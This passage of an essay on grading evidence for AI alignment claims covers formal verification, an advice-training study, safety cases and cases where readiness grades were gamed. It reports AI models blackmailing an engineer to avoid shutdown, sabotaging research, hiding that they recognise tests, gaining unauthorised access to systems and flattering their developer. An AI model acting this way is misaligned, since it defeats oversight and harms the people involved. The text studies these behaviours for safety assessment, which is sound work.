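| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | People judge safety by intuition |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
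| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks supplying some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the guarantee covers every possible world | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts people have audited |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
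| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context |

Verifiers range from tests that give no firm guarantee to formal proofs. Proved limits on the probability of failure fall in between, as do estimates that become more accurate with more computing power.

These ladders rank approaches by how much safety each would provide *if it worked*, although they look like evidence maturity scales. A plan for a level 7 specification gets a 7 even if nobody knows how to write that specification. A reader who mistook these rankings for readiness levels would get the order almost backwards, because the highest levels are the hardest to reach and have the least evidence behind them.

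Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the threats people most fear are too complex to model and that nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not tell us whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

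They answer the charge of complexity in several ways. A model can include its own uncertainty, and for human behaviour it can list a wide range of possible actions and require safety under all of them. They also argue that an AI that could carry out a complicated, dangerous plan would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs predictions only about the things it depends on, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong. Their best answer is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people examine them.

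Specifications may be even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what harm is. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

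Mathematicians also have a safeguard against bad formal statements that safety engineers lack. Xena remarks that the strongest evidence that the formal statement of the finite simple groups theorem is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. A misstated version would probably have been false, and so impossible to prove. But mistakes in a safety specification often make it easier to prove. If the definition of harm leaves out financial loss, an AI that empties people's bank accounts can satisfy the specification.

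Since 2024, verifiers have benefited most from progress in AI. Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped that automated theorem proving would make verifiers easier to build, and AI systems now write machine-checked proofs millions of lines long. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as its first director.

Some of the most concrete progress has come without modelling the AI at all. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that PocketFlow, a small piece of software through which a language model takes actions, allows only what its policy permits. The proof assumes that the model might request any action the software recognises. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being aligned, but it does require every outside effect to pass through the verified software. It wouldn't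 cover a model that escaped through a bug in the operating system, though the theorem would still be true. It also doesn't cover truthfulness or deception, because the software checks requested actions, not what the model means.

### One in a million, if the model is right

Suppose that a developer proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million, provided that the world model is right. Suppose also that experts put the chance that the world model is wrong at 5%. The proof gives no protection in that case, so the worst assumption is that harm would be certain:

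chance of harm ≤ 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05000095

The guarantee of one in a million has become an overall limit of about 5%, or one in 20. If the developer tightened the guarantee to one in a billion, the limit would still be about 5%, whereas halving the doubt about the world model would halve the limit.

The 5% is an upper bound, and the risk could be much lower because a wrong model could be wrong in a harmless way. If a wrong model led to harm only once in every 1,000 cases, the total risk would be about 0.005%. But the developer has not proved that rate and would need other evidence for it.

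Small chances of error also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give (1 − ε)^*n* as the minimum probability that the guarantee holds for *n* steps, when the world model's chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step. If ε is 0.1%, that minimum is only about 37% after 1,000 steps. A system could limit the damage by monitoring for signs that the world no longer fits the model and stopping safely when it finds one.

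### Labels for alignment theory

Proof status can grade only claims that somebody has stated exactly. That covers a small part of alignment research:

| Claim | Suitable label | What the label leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An honest AI debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent | Theorem, assuming stability | Whether real debates are stable |
| PocketFlow lets through only permitted actions | Machine-checked theorem, assuming that every effect passes through it | Whether the AI has another way out |
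| A model's abilities may carry over to new areas while its good behaviour does not | Informal argument | What exactly would count as an example |
| A training method makes models less deceptive | None; rate the experiments instead | – |

Like Schoenfeld's result about primes, the debate theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues is conditional. Schoenfeld assumed a mathematical statement that somebody could prove once and for all. The debate theorem assumes stability, which means, roughly, that the outcome of a debate doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities that the debaters estimate. That may be true for some questions and false for others, so researchers would have to support it with evidence for each use. The label for an alignment theorem should therefore list its assumptions and rate the evidence for each of them, because the word "theorem" alone would hide the weakest part of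 the argument.

Many influential ideas in alignment are arguments in ordinary language, with no theorem and often no experiment. Jaffe and Quinn's vocabulary would help to label them, though even "conjecture" would often be too strong. A conjecture is precise enough for a counterexample to refute it, and claims about a model's "goals" can't be that precise until researchers agree on what the word means. "Informal argument" would be more accurate, with the premises written out so that readers can dispute them one at a time. An author who works out the argument in a simplified mathematical model could call it a "heuristic argument" and list what the model leaves out.

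Such labels should not decide which ideas deserve attention. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued, without a proof or an experiment, that a model might behave well in training only to avoid being changed. The right label for that idea would have been "informal argument", but the idea gave later experimenters something specific to look for.

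## How would one alignment result fare on every scale?

Most of the examples so far suited the scale used to grade them. Grading one result on all four scales is a harder test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a good candidate because it reports a striking success, an instructive failure, and an explanation that goes beyond both results.

### Training a model to give advice

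The study follows up on tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI models faced fictional dilemmas at work. In the best-known test, a model that handles a company's email reads that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from across the industry sometimes tried to blackmail him.

Kutasov and colleagues wanted to train such behaviour out of Claude. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and used three tests that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Without extra training, it did so 22% of the time, averaged across the three tests.

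They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, using only answers in which it had behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when they generated the answers under special instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and then deleted the instructions before training. In these answers, the model was more likely to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the temptation.

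They then tried a very different kind of data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to pick a figure and suggests ways to speed up the approvals. After drafting each answer, Claude compared it with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act) and rewrote it to fit better.

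| Extra training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, bad answers removed | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, best special instructions | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | Not stated | 19% |

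The study's introduction gives the advice result as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. Even so, the advice data did as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, using one twenty-eighth as much text.

The two methods gave different results on a broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, whereas the advice-trained model had the best overall audit result. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have thought the methods equally good. A released model showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5.

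But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving advice. Without the final rewriting, the advice data barely helped. Kutasov and colleagues describe that rewriting only for the advice data, so a model trained on test-like dilemmas with equally polished answers might also have done better on the audit.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate experiment with a higher starting rate of blackmail, this training cut the rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

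### Three claims, four scales

Someone could draw at least three conclusions from these results:

- Narrow: training on advice reduces Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in these three tests.
- General: training of this kind makes Claude models behave better in situations unlike the training data.
- Broad: training of this kind will align models much stronger than today's.

The grades below are the author's own worked illustration, and another grader could reasonably differ by a step.

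| Claim | Readiness level | Certainty of evidence | Causal rung | Proof status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 | Moderate | 2 | None |
| General | 4 | Low | 2 | None |
| Broad | 1 | Very low | 2, from weaker models | Informal argument |

The readiness levels come from the nine-level draft for alignment methods. The narrow claim gets a 5 because Sonnet 4 is the intended model and the three tests are the whole environment. Level 5 also requires models that researchers have trained to misbehave, but Sonnet 4 misbehaved often enough without such training. Level 6 requires an outside team to try to defeat the method, and the study reports no such attempt.

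The general claim gets a 4 because the audit differed from the training data and related methods also worked on a smaller Claude model. Level 5 would require more realistic tasks. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) calls the blackmail scenario "highly contrived". Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people". That is a sensible aim for a demonstration, but a model may more easily recognise a vivid scenario as fiction.

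There is some evidence that Claude models recognise tests. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes an experiment on Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas. The model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8% when researchers suppressed the internal signal that it was being tested. One possible explanation is that the training had taught it to recognise tests, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

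The broad claim, "align stronger models", gets only a 1 because it is too unspecific for level 2. That level requires researchers to state which misbehaviour and which models a method covers, and what would count as failure.

For certainty of evidence, all three claims start at "high" because the researchers compared trained and untrained copies of the same model:

| Step | Narrow | General | Broad |
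|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | Down one | Down one | Down one |
| Indirectness | – | Down one | Down two |
| Inconsistency, imprecision, publication bias | – | – | – |
| Rating | Moderate | Low | Very low |

Every claim loses a level for risk of bias, because Anthropic designed the training, ran the tests and tried many versions of the data before choosing the best. A reviewer might restore that level for the narrow claim, because a lucky choice of dataset is unlikely to explain a fall of 21 percentage points. Outside replication would be a better reason to restore it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also substantially reduced this type of misbehaviour by training models on documents about how they should behave, but three people worked on both studies.

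Indirectness doesn't affect the narrow claim, which is only about the tests. The general claim loses one level because the tests and the audit were simulations covering a limited range of situations. It would have lost two if the researchers had tested the model only on cases like its training data. They deliberately trained it on one kind of situation and tested it on another, so they checked part of the general claim directly.

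The broad claim loses two levels because nobody has tested the models it covers. Kutasov and colleagues saw improvements in every released model from Opus 4.5 onwards, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods work at larger scales. The closest other evidence is from Chen and colleagues, whose fixes for other failures still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, they used different methods, and even their larger models were small by 2026 standards.

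The other three steps don't lower the rating, though imprecision is a close call. The study's main text doesn't give the number of training runs behind each figure. But several versions of the data each reduced the rate to between 1% and 3%, and each version needed its own run, so one lucky run can't explain the result. The differences between 1%, 2% and 3% may well be noise.

### Does the reasoning make the difference?

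On the causal scale, the experiments reach rung 2, because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect. "Reduces misbehaviour" is also a rung 2 claim, so the wording matches the evidence.

As their study's title suggests, Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that the advice data works because it teaches the model *why* some actions are better than others. Leaving out the rewriting step was an intervention, so it supports the claim that rewriting the answers matters. But rewriting may have changed an answer's tone, length and caution as well as its reasons, so the result doesn't show that the reasons made the difference.

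Another of their results suggests that reasons aren't the whole explanation. They placed an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved answers in the training data, and this reduced misbehaviour further, even though the instruction gave the model no extra reasons to behave well.

Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, compared Google's Gemini with Olmo, an open model, and looked for the training examples behind certain traits, including blackmail. Removing some small sets of prompts did not remove the behaviour, but having a different model write the answers to those prompts did. This supports the finding that good answers matter more than filtering out bad ones. But it also suggests a rival explanation, that a model picks up traits from whichever model wrote its training answers, whatever reasons the answers contain.

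A more direct test would use pairs of answers with the same advice, tone and length, where only one answer in each pair gives reasons. If only the answers with reasons reduced misbehaviour, the title's claim would have its own rung 2 evidence. None of these experiments address the rung 3 question of whether a particular model would have blackmailed the engineer in a particular conversation if its training had left out the reasons.

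Proof status adds little here. The narrow and general claims rest on experiments, so they get no label. The broad claim rests largely on a verbal argument that a model that has learned principles should cope better with new situations, because principles apply to situations that no list of examples covers. That argument is plausible, but the highest label it can get is "informal argument".

### Why the claim matters more than the scale

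The scales disagree because they grade different things. Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so someone grading only how close the method is to real use might give it a 9. A clinical reviewer would give that fact little weight, because the same models also received other training improvements and Anthropic did not release versions trained without these methods for comparison. The method would also get a 9 on the draft readiness levels if they didn't require evidence that it works in real use, which use alone doesn't provide.

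A level 5 and a rating of "moderate" have no common unit, but we can compare the decisions they would support. On both scales, the grade for the narrow claim would support trying the training on a company's next model, while the grade for the broad claim would not justify giving a stronger model more freedom. With the same data, the decision depends on which claim is graded rather than which of these two scales is used.

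The causal rung is an exception because it grades the type of experiment, so it stays at 2 however broad the claim is. A funder who looked only at the rung couldn't tell a result about Sonnet 4 from a forecast about every future model.

Rewording a claim can raise its grade without any new experiment. Suppose Anthropic replaced the broad claim with "this training will reduce blackmail in our next model in these three tests". The new claim specifies a misbehaviour, a model and how the claim could fail, so the existing results on weaker models would raise it from level 1 to level 4. Its certainty would improve less, perhaps to "low", because the evidence would still come from other models. The new wording is also more useful because somebody could test it within months.

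### How well does alignment training generalise?

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post for Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey (2026) judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This is an expert's summary of experience, so it doesn't change the readiness level or the causal rung, which record what researchers have done. It doesn't affect the narrow claim either. It matters most for the general claim, because a reviewer has to judge how likely good results in simulations are to carry over to real situations. If most alignment training carries over badly, a method that seems to be an exception needs more evidence than usual.

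Lindsey wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, when Anthropic had been using their methods in its released models for about a year. He would be unlikely to have described the problem that way if those methods had solved it. But "often" allows exceptions, and Kutasov and colleagues tested whether their training carried over. "Low" still seems right for the claim that such training *improves* behaviour in new situations, though "very low" would be fairer for the claim that it does so *reliably*.

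Real incidents support that caution. Anthropic has reported four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These show that good test results haven't prevented serious misbehaviour in practice. They don't show that the training failed to help, because nobody knows what the same models would have done without it.

A blackmail test would miss subtler failures. Qureshi summarises an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, who asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Evans considers current alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for much more capable systems.

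Evan Hubinger, a co-author of the study, has similar doubts about the broad claim. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. The evidence for an alignment method could therefore weaken with each new model, even if the method worked just as well.

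### Safety cases keep the argument

A label such as "low" records only the overall judgement on these considerations, while a safety case also records the argument for it. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the format in 1965. Feakins and colleagues, assurance researchers at the University of York, explain how it works.

A safety case has a goal at the top, such as "this system does not lead to catastrophic impact". The next level lists the hazardous events that could defeat the goal. In the York example, these are help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. Each event has its own sub-goals, with arguments for why certain controls during development, deployment and later use keep it in check. The evidence at the bottom consists of references to data or results. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring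 Notation. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in that notation.

Suppose a company wants to let a model manage its email. The safety case might argue that the model has had advice training, that models with this training rarely misbehave in tests, and that the model will therefore rarely misbehave in the office. Readers can see that the last step is the doubtful one and ask for better evidence for it.

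Feakins and colleagues like the idea of safety cases for AI but think that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases concentrate on the release of a finished model and argue, in effect, that it is safe because nobody could find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their products, for example by checking what bird strikes do to propellers, but their safety argument depends mainly on design decisions that reduced the danger throughout development.

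The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because engineers choose the shape and material of a propeller, while much of a model's behaviour emerges from training in ways that nobody fully understands. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Still, *Teaching Claude Why* is partly the kind of evidence that Feakins and colleagues want, because it links specific training decisions to a specific hazard. A developer could cite it alongside the final tests.

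They also found missing arguments. One published case offers evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", but no reasoning to explain why that evidence is enough. Other cases cover only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. An email assistant that blackmailed one employee would fall outside that definition, even though the same flaw might cause a catastrophe in a more powerful system.

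A badly done safety case becomes what assurance researchers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt fears that safety cases distort people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a good answer if developers start the safety case with the first design decisions, but not if they write it in the week before release.

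The critics disagree with some of their colleagues about how far to divide up a case. Feakins and colleagues worry that separate cases for stages such as pretraining would hide how the stages affect each other. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want developers to give customers a safety case for the model as a component, which developers don't currently do. Both views can be right. The company with the email assistant didn't train the model, so it can't write that part of the argument and needs the developer's case, including the assumptions about use that might not hold in its own office.

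### Grades inside a safety case

The York example also shows where grades could help. Its evidence includes research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The diagram shows where that result fits into the argument, but not how strongly it supports the claim above it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) addresses a related problem using Assurance 2.0, a method for building a case and judging how much confidence it deserves. It applies the method to arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

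The email assistant's case could use a different scale for each kind of evidence. These entries are invented, apart from the first grade:

| Claim in the case | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes the model less likely to blackmail or sabotage | Advice-training experiments | Low certainty |
| Good test results don't depend on recognising the tests | None yet | No grade |
| The model can write only to approved addresses | Formal proof about the mail software | Machine-checked, if all mail passes through it |
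| A monitor stops harmful messages | Trials in which an outside team tried to get past it | Readiness level 6 |

Nobody has to combine these grades into a single number. The empty second row is as informative as the others, because it shows which experiment the company should run next. The case can also hold despite a low grade on one claim, if it doesn't rely much on that claim. For example, allowing the model to write only to approved addresses works equally well whether or not its training succeeded, although the model could still blackmail someone at one of those addresses.

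A grade inside a case has to fit the case's claim. The advice-training study was rated "moderate" for the three tests, but it is rated "low" here because the claim is about a real office.

Engineers in many industries also decide what grade is good enough by assigning safety integrity levels, which set how dependable a safeguard must be according to the risk it controls. Feakins and colleagues suggest similar standards for AI, but note long-standing reservations about such levels. A safety case could list the required grade next to the achieved one. A company might accept "low" for the training of an assistant that only drafts messages for a person to check. For an assistant that can send payments, it might require "moderate" and a safeguard that would still work if the training had failed.

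## How have such labels been gamed and misread?

A company that must show "moderate" evidence before its assistant can send payments has a reason to conclude that its evidence is moderate. Interpretability researchers often claimed more than their methods supported even though no approval depended on their wording, and the temptation to overclaim grows when a grade brings money or permission. In other fields, people have obtained better grades without better evidence, and readers have drawn conclusions that honest grades did not support.

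### The parts missing from the Columbia list

The US Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines, which will carry up to 70% of the country's nuclear warheads. In 2015 a Navy team assessed the design and listed two technologies as critical: a classified "stern area system" and equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air. In GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2017), auditors applied their own definition of a critical technology and added four more:

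| Technology GAO added | Why it was risky | Why the Navy's team left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Electric drive | Other current US submarines use a mechanical drive | Not a "technology development effort" |
| Propulsor and stern | New designs, which had to differ from earlier ones in size and weight | Not a "technology development effort" |
| Nuclear reactor | It has to last the submarine's whole life without refuelling | A different Navy office manages it |
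| Missile compartment | New materials, and suppliers who had made no missile tubes since the early 1990s | The team did not evaluate it |

The electric drive is the clearest omission. The Navy's team agreed that the submarine depended on it and that its use was new and unproven, but left it off the list because of the phrase "technology development effort", which their assessment never defined.

The four missing technologies received no readiness level, so the legal requirement for TRL 6 at Milestone B did not apply to them. Their omission did not raise the programme's lowest grade, because the stern area system was listed at TRL 4 and needed a waiver. The Navy could replace or drop parts of that system and accept a less capable submarine, but it could not do without a propulsion system. A programme's lowest grade does not show how many parts are weak or which of them the project could do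 without.

The Department of Defense rejected the criticism, citing a 2011 policy that readiness assessments should cover "technology maturity, as opposed to engineering and integration risk". It argued that GAO's definition would make nearly every system on a submarine critical. GAO replied that the same policy required programmes to use the department's own, broader definition, and that nobody had explained how to separate technology from engineering. GAO did not accuse the Navy of deceit. Other Navy documents listed three of the four technologies as key efforts, with plans for managing their risks, so the Navy's engineers knew about the risks, but Congress received a certification based on the short list.

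The first submarine is now late, and there is some support for blaming the omission. In 2017 a manufacturing defect in the first full-size motor for the electric drive needed up to nine months of repairs. Defense Daily's *GAO Outlines Columbia Technology And Schedule Issues* describes a later finding that several of the technologies GAO had called critical were still immature, although the Navy had reported the reactor as mature since 2018.

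Other causes seem to have mattered more. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (2024) cites late materials and design documents, and poor construction performance. 19FortyFive blames late steam turbines and late bow and stern sections. By July 2025 the submarine was at least 18 months behind its contract schedule, and GAO attributes the latest cost increases mainly to the shipbuilders' performance and to test planning. Immature technology may have contributed to the late designs, as GAO had warned it would, but GAO's later explanations focus on suppliers and shipyards.

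The recovery also suggests that unproven technology was not the main obstacle, because more welders would not have helped so much if it had been. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that at the pace of work in early 2026, the submarine would have taken about four more years to finish. After the builders introduced 24-hour shifts and raised wages, among other changes, the weekly pace rose to nearly 2.5 times its earlier level. The Navy again expects delivery in 2028.

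### The same scale exposed the omission

Supporters of readiness levels can answer that GAO found the missing technologies by using the same scale. Its auditors compared the Navy's list with a written definition, asked which parts had run at full size in realistic conditions, and published the differences. They could do this without designing a submarine themselves. If the Navy had only told Congress that the risk was "manageable", the auditors would have had no list to check.

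This is a good defence, but the check depended on GAO being able to read Navy documents and question officials, and it came late. The audit took 19 months, and the report appeared 11 months after the programme had passed Milestone B and three months after the Navy awarded the contract for detailed design. It was still in time for later decisions. The Navy had yet to ask for another $8.7 billion to build the first submarine, and a law passed in the same month as the report required the Navy to keep Congress informed about the programme.

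An AI company could make a similar omission by calling its weakest safeguard "routine engineering" or by leaving out a component that belongs to another team. The Columbia case shows that an outsider with a fixed definition and access to the documents can catch such an omission, but not that catching it improves the product. An outsider who sees only the company's published list could not catch it.

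### Loosening the definitions

Someone can also keep every item on the list but make the levels easier to reach. Héder argues that readiness levels lost much of their content as they spread from NASA to the European Union's research funds. The European Space Agency's handbook describes each level in detail and explains how to assess it. Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme from 2014 to 2020, described each level in one line for most fields. At level 6, for instance, researchers had to demonstrate a technology in a "relevant environment", but in most fields nobody had defined that environment.

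Héder predicted that applicants would abuse readiness levels to get funding. For example, one call was for paper-based electronics projects that started at level 3 and aimed for level 5. This gave applicants a reason to report a level 2 idea as level 3, or work that had already reached level 5 as level 4. The definitions were so short that a reviewer would have struggled to prove either claim wrong.

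The funding rules added to the pressure. One scheme offered €1–2 million to take a technology from level 6 to level 9, and Héder estimates that this usually costs at least ten times as much. The expert group behind the policy also seemed to expect almost no failures. Even if only 10% of projects failed at each of the eight steps from level 1 to level 9, 43% (0.9⁸) would reach level 9. A researcher who has too little money and whose funder expects success will be tempted to stretch the meaning of "demonstrated".

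It is still unclear whether the abuse happened. When Héder wrote, hardly any of the projects had finished, and he said it was too early to judge the policy. No public audit since then appears to have compared the levels EU applicants claimed with the levels an independent assessor would have given. In 2017 the European Commission published detailed guidance for renewable energy, which addressed his complaint in that one field.

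The closest evidence comes from a US Army air defence programme. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) describes how the programme made its own assessment and found some critical technologies less mature than its contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. GAO revealed the disagreement but did not explain it, so it may have been an honest one. But it arose in a field with much fuller definitions than the EU's, which suggests that someone still needs to check how people apply even good definitions.

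The draft levels for alignment methods also contain loose phrases. Level 6 requires an outside team to try to defeat the method, and a company could satisfy that wording by hiring two friendly contractors for an afternoon. Héder points out that SHA-1, a method for detecting whether someone has altered a message, went from reliable to obsolete without changing, because cheaper computing made it practical to attack. He concludes that a readiness level for such an information technology means nothing without an environment and a date. An alignment grade would likewise have to name the model, the attacks and the date of the test.

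Detailed rules reduce honest confusion, as Mustafa and colleagues found with GRADE. But their raters gained nothing from a high rating, so the result isn't evidence that detailed rules restrain people who would benefit from one.

### A registry that one good result could enter

From 1997 a US government agency ran the National Registry of Evidence-based Programs and Practices. Schools, clinics and local authorities used it to choose programmes for preventing or treating addiction and mental illness. For years, developers could nominate their own programmes, and one favourable outcome from one controlled study was enough to qualify. The registry scored the quality of the research, but a low score did not keep a programme out.

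This is a low bar because a study can measure many outcomes. Suppose that a useless programme has a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one outcome. If the researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks favourable is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

The agency tightened its rules in 2015, but critics such as the public health researcher Dennis Gorman argued that the evidence for many new entries was still weak. In January 2018 the government closed the registry. Elinore McCance-Katz, the official responsible, said that relying on developers' submissions had skewed the list and that users could not depend on its grades. A search for "schizophrenia" often returned few or no results even though good treatments exist, perhaps because no developer stood to gain from nominating a well-established treatment.

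A registry of alignment methods could easily have the same problems. Inventors would nominate their new training methods, but nobody would bother to nominate an ordinary precaution such as giving a model fewer permissions. Readers might then treat being listed as a grade and ignore the scores.

Some registries are stricter. Blueprints for Healthy Youth Development, an American registry of programmes for young people, gives its highest label only after an independent team has replicated the results. This keeps a programme from earning that label on the basis of a single lucky study. It is harder to show that using a strict registry leads to better results, because the places that use one may differ in many other ways from places that don't.

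### Choosing an easy target

A company can follow every rule and still get a flattering grade by making a modest claim. This can happen under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. An accredited laboratory checks a product against stated security requirements, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise the certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), which classifies the ways such evaluations fail. An "evaluation assurance level" from 1 to 7 shows how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product. A separate document, often a standard "protection profile", sets out which threats the product has to withstand.

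Microsoft's Windows 2000 received level 4 in October 2002. *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), from NIAP, the US body that reviewed the work, states that the evaluation assumed "a relatively benign environment". It assumed that administrators were competent and trustworthy, that all the information was equally sensitive, and that every computer on the network was under the same management. The profile covered only "inadvertent or casual attempts" by users to get round the controls. In 2002, an office computer on the internet also faced determined attackers from outside the organisation.

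Windows 2000's level 4 rating under the Common Criteria showed how carefully a laboratory had checked a modest claim. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002), a computer scientist who had designed a security-focused operating system, complained of "grade inflation" in the Common Criteria. He advised people to read "moderate" risk in the protection profile, the set of security requirements used in the evaluation, as "low", because the term came from a time when computers were not routinely online. He still thought the levels had some meaning, since evaluators examine the design documents at level 4 but not at level 3.

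Microsoft doesn't deserve all the blame. The US government wrote the profile, which replaced an older rating that many buyers asked for, and Microsoft went beyond the level 3 it required. The case also shows that letting the buyer choose the threats is not always enough of a safeguard. The buyer chose them here, and they were still too mild for the way most people used the product.

The evidence that higher certification levels mean safer products is mixed. *sec-certs* (2023) matched 3,114 known vulnerabilities to 362 certified products. Products with stricter assurance requirements tended to have less severe vulnerabilities, but their makers may be more careful anyway. The most common kinds of flaw were similar to those in open-source software. Researchers have also found critical flaws in products certified at high levels. One, ROCA, let attackers calculate a secret key from the matching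 public key, and led Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards.

AI developers have many opportunities to choose an easy test. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) mentions reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark and then released a different one. A milder version would be to test a monitor only on models that don't know it is there. The grade should therefore describe the opponent, for example "level 6 against an outside team that had two weeks and knew how the monitor worked". Readers who check the grade could then see whether the test was easy.

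### One certificate for every use

Many readers of the Windows 2000 certificate did not look at its assumptions, which were on the eighth page of the official report. Microsoft's *Overview* told customers that the certification covered "the broadest set of real world scenarios". It cautioned that certified products can have vulnerabilities but did not mention the assumption of a benign environment. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, the security specialist Adam Shostack observed that people considered level 4 good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed that businesses thought so, but said they were wrong because attackers routinely broke into such systems.

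A clear statement of scope does not keep people within it, even when they are trained professionals. In medicine, the permitted use is much easier to find, because regulators approve a drug for named conditions and the label lists them. But doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of the use of common drugs in American doctors' offices was for unapproved purposes, and that about three-quarters of that use had little or no scientific support.

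The scope of a drug's approval still carried useful information. In 2016 Tewodros Eguale and colleagues reported that, among about 46,000 patients in Quebec, harmful drug reactions were roughly 50% more common when doctors prescribed a drug for an unapproved use without strong evidence than when they prescribed it for an approved one. Unapproved uses with strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones. The study was observational, and patients who receive unusual prescriptions may be sicker to begin with. But the results fit the idea that a grade is a poor guide outside the use it was given for, unless separate evidence supports the new use.

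The same thing could happen to an assistant that a company has tested only for drafting emails. The results look good, a customer connects it to the payment system, and nobody asks whether the old grade still applies. Judging by the figures from medicine, a warning in the documentation would probably not prevent this. Unlike a drug regulator, a developer can keep the payment tool switched off until somebody has graded that use. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, and it requires a developer who is willing to disappoint a paying customer.

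### "Uncertain" read as "useless"

Readers can also misuse a cautious grade. In January 2023 Cochrane updated its review of physical measures against respiratory viruses. Six trials with nearly 14,000 people had compared medical masks with no masks in the community and counted laboratory-confirmed flu or COVID-19. The combined risk in the mask groups was 1.01 times the risk in the others (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.42). The reviewers rated the certainty as moderate and wrote that masks "probably" made little or no difference. They also warned that the trials had a high risk of bias and that many participants had not worn their masks as asked.

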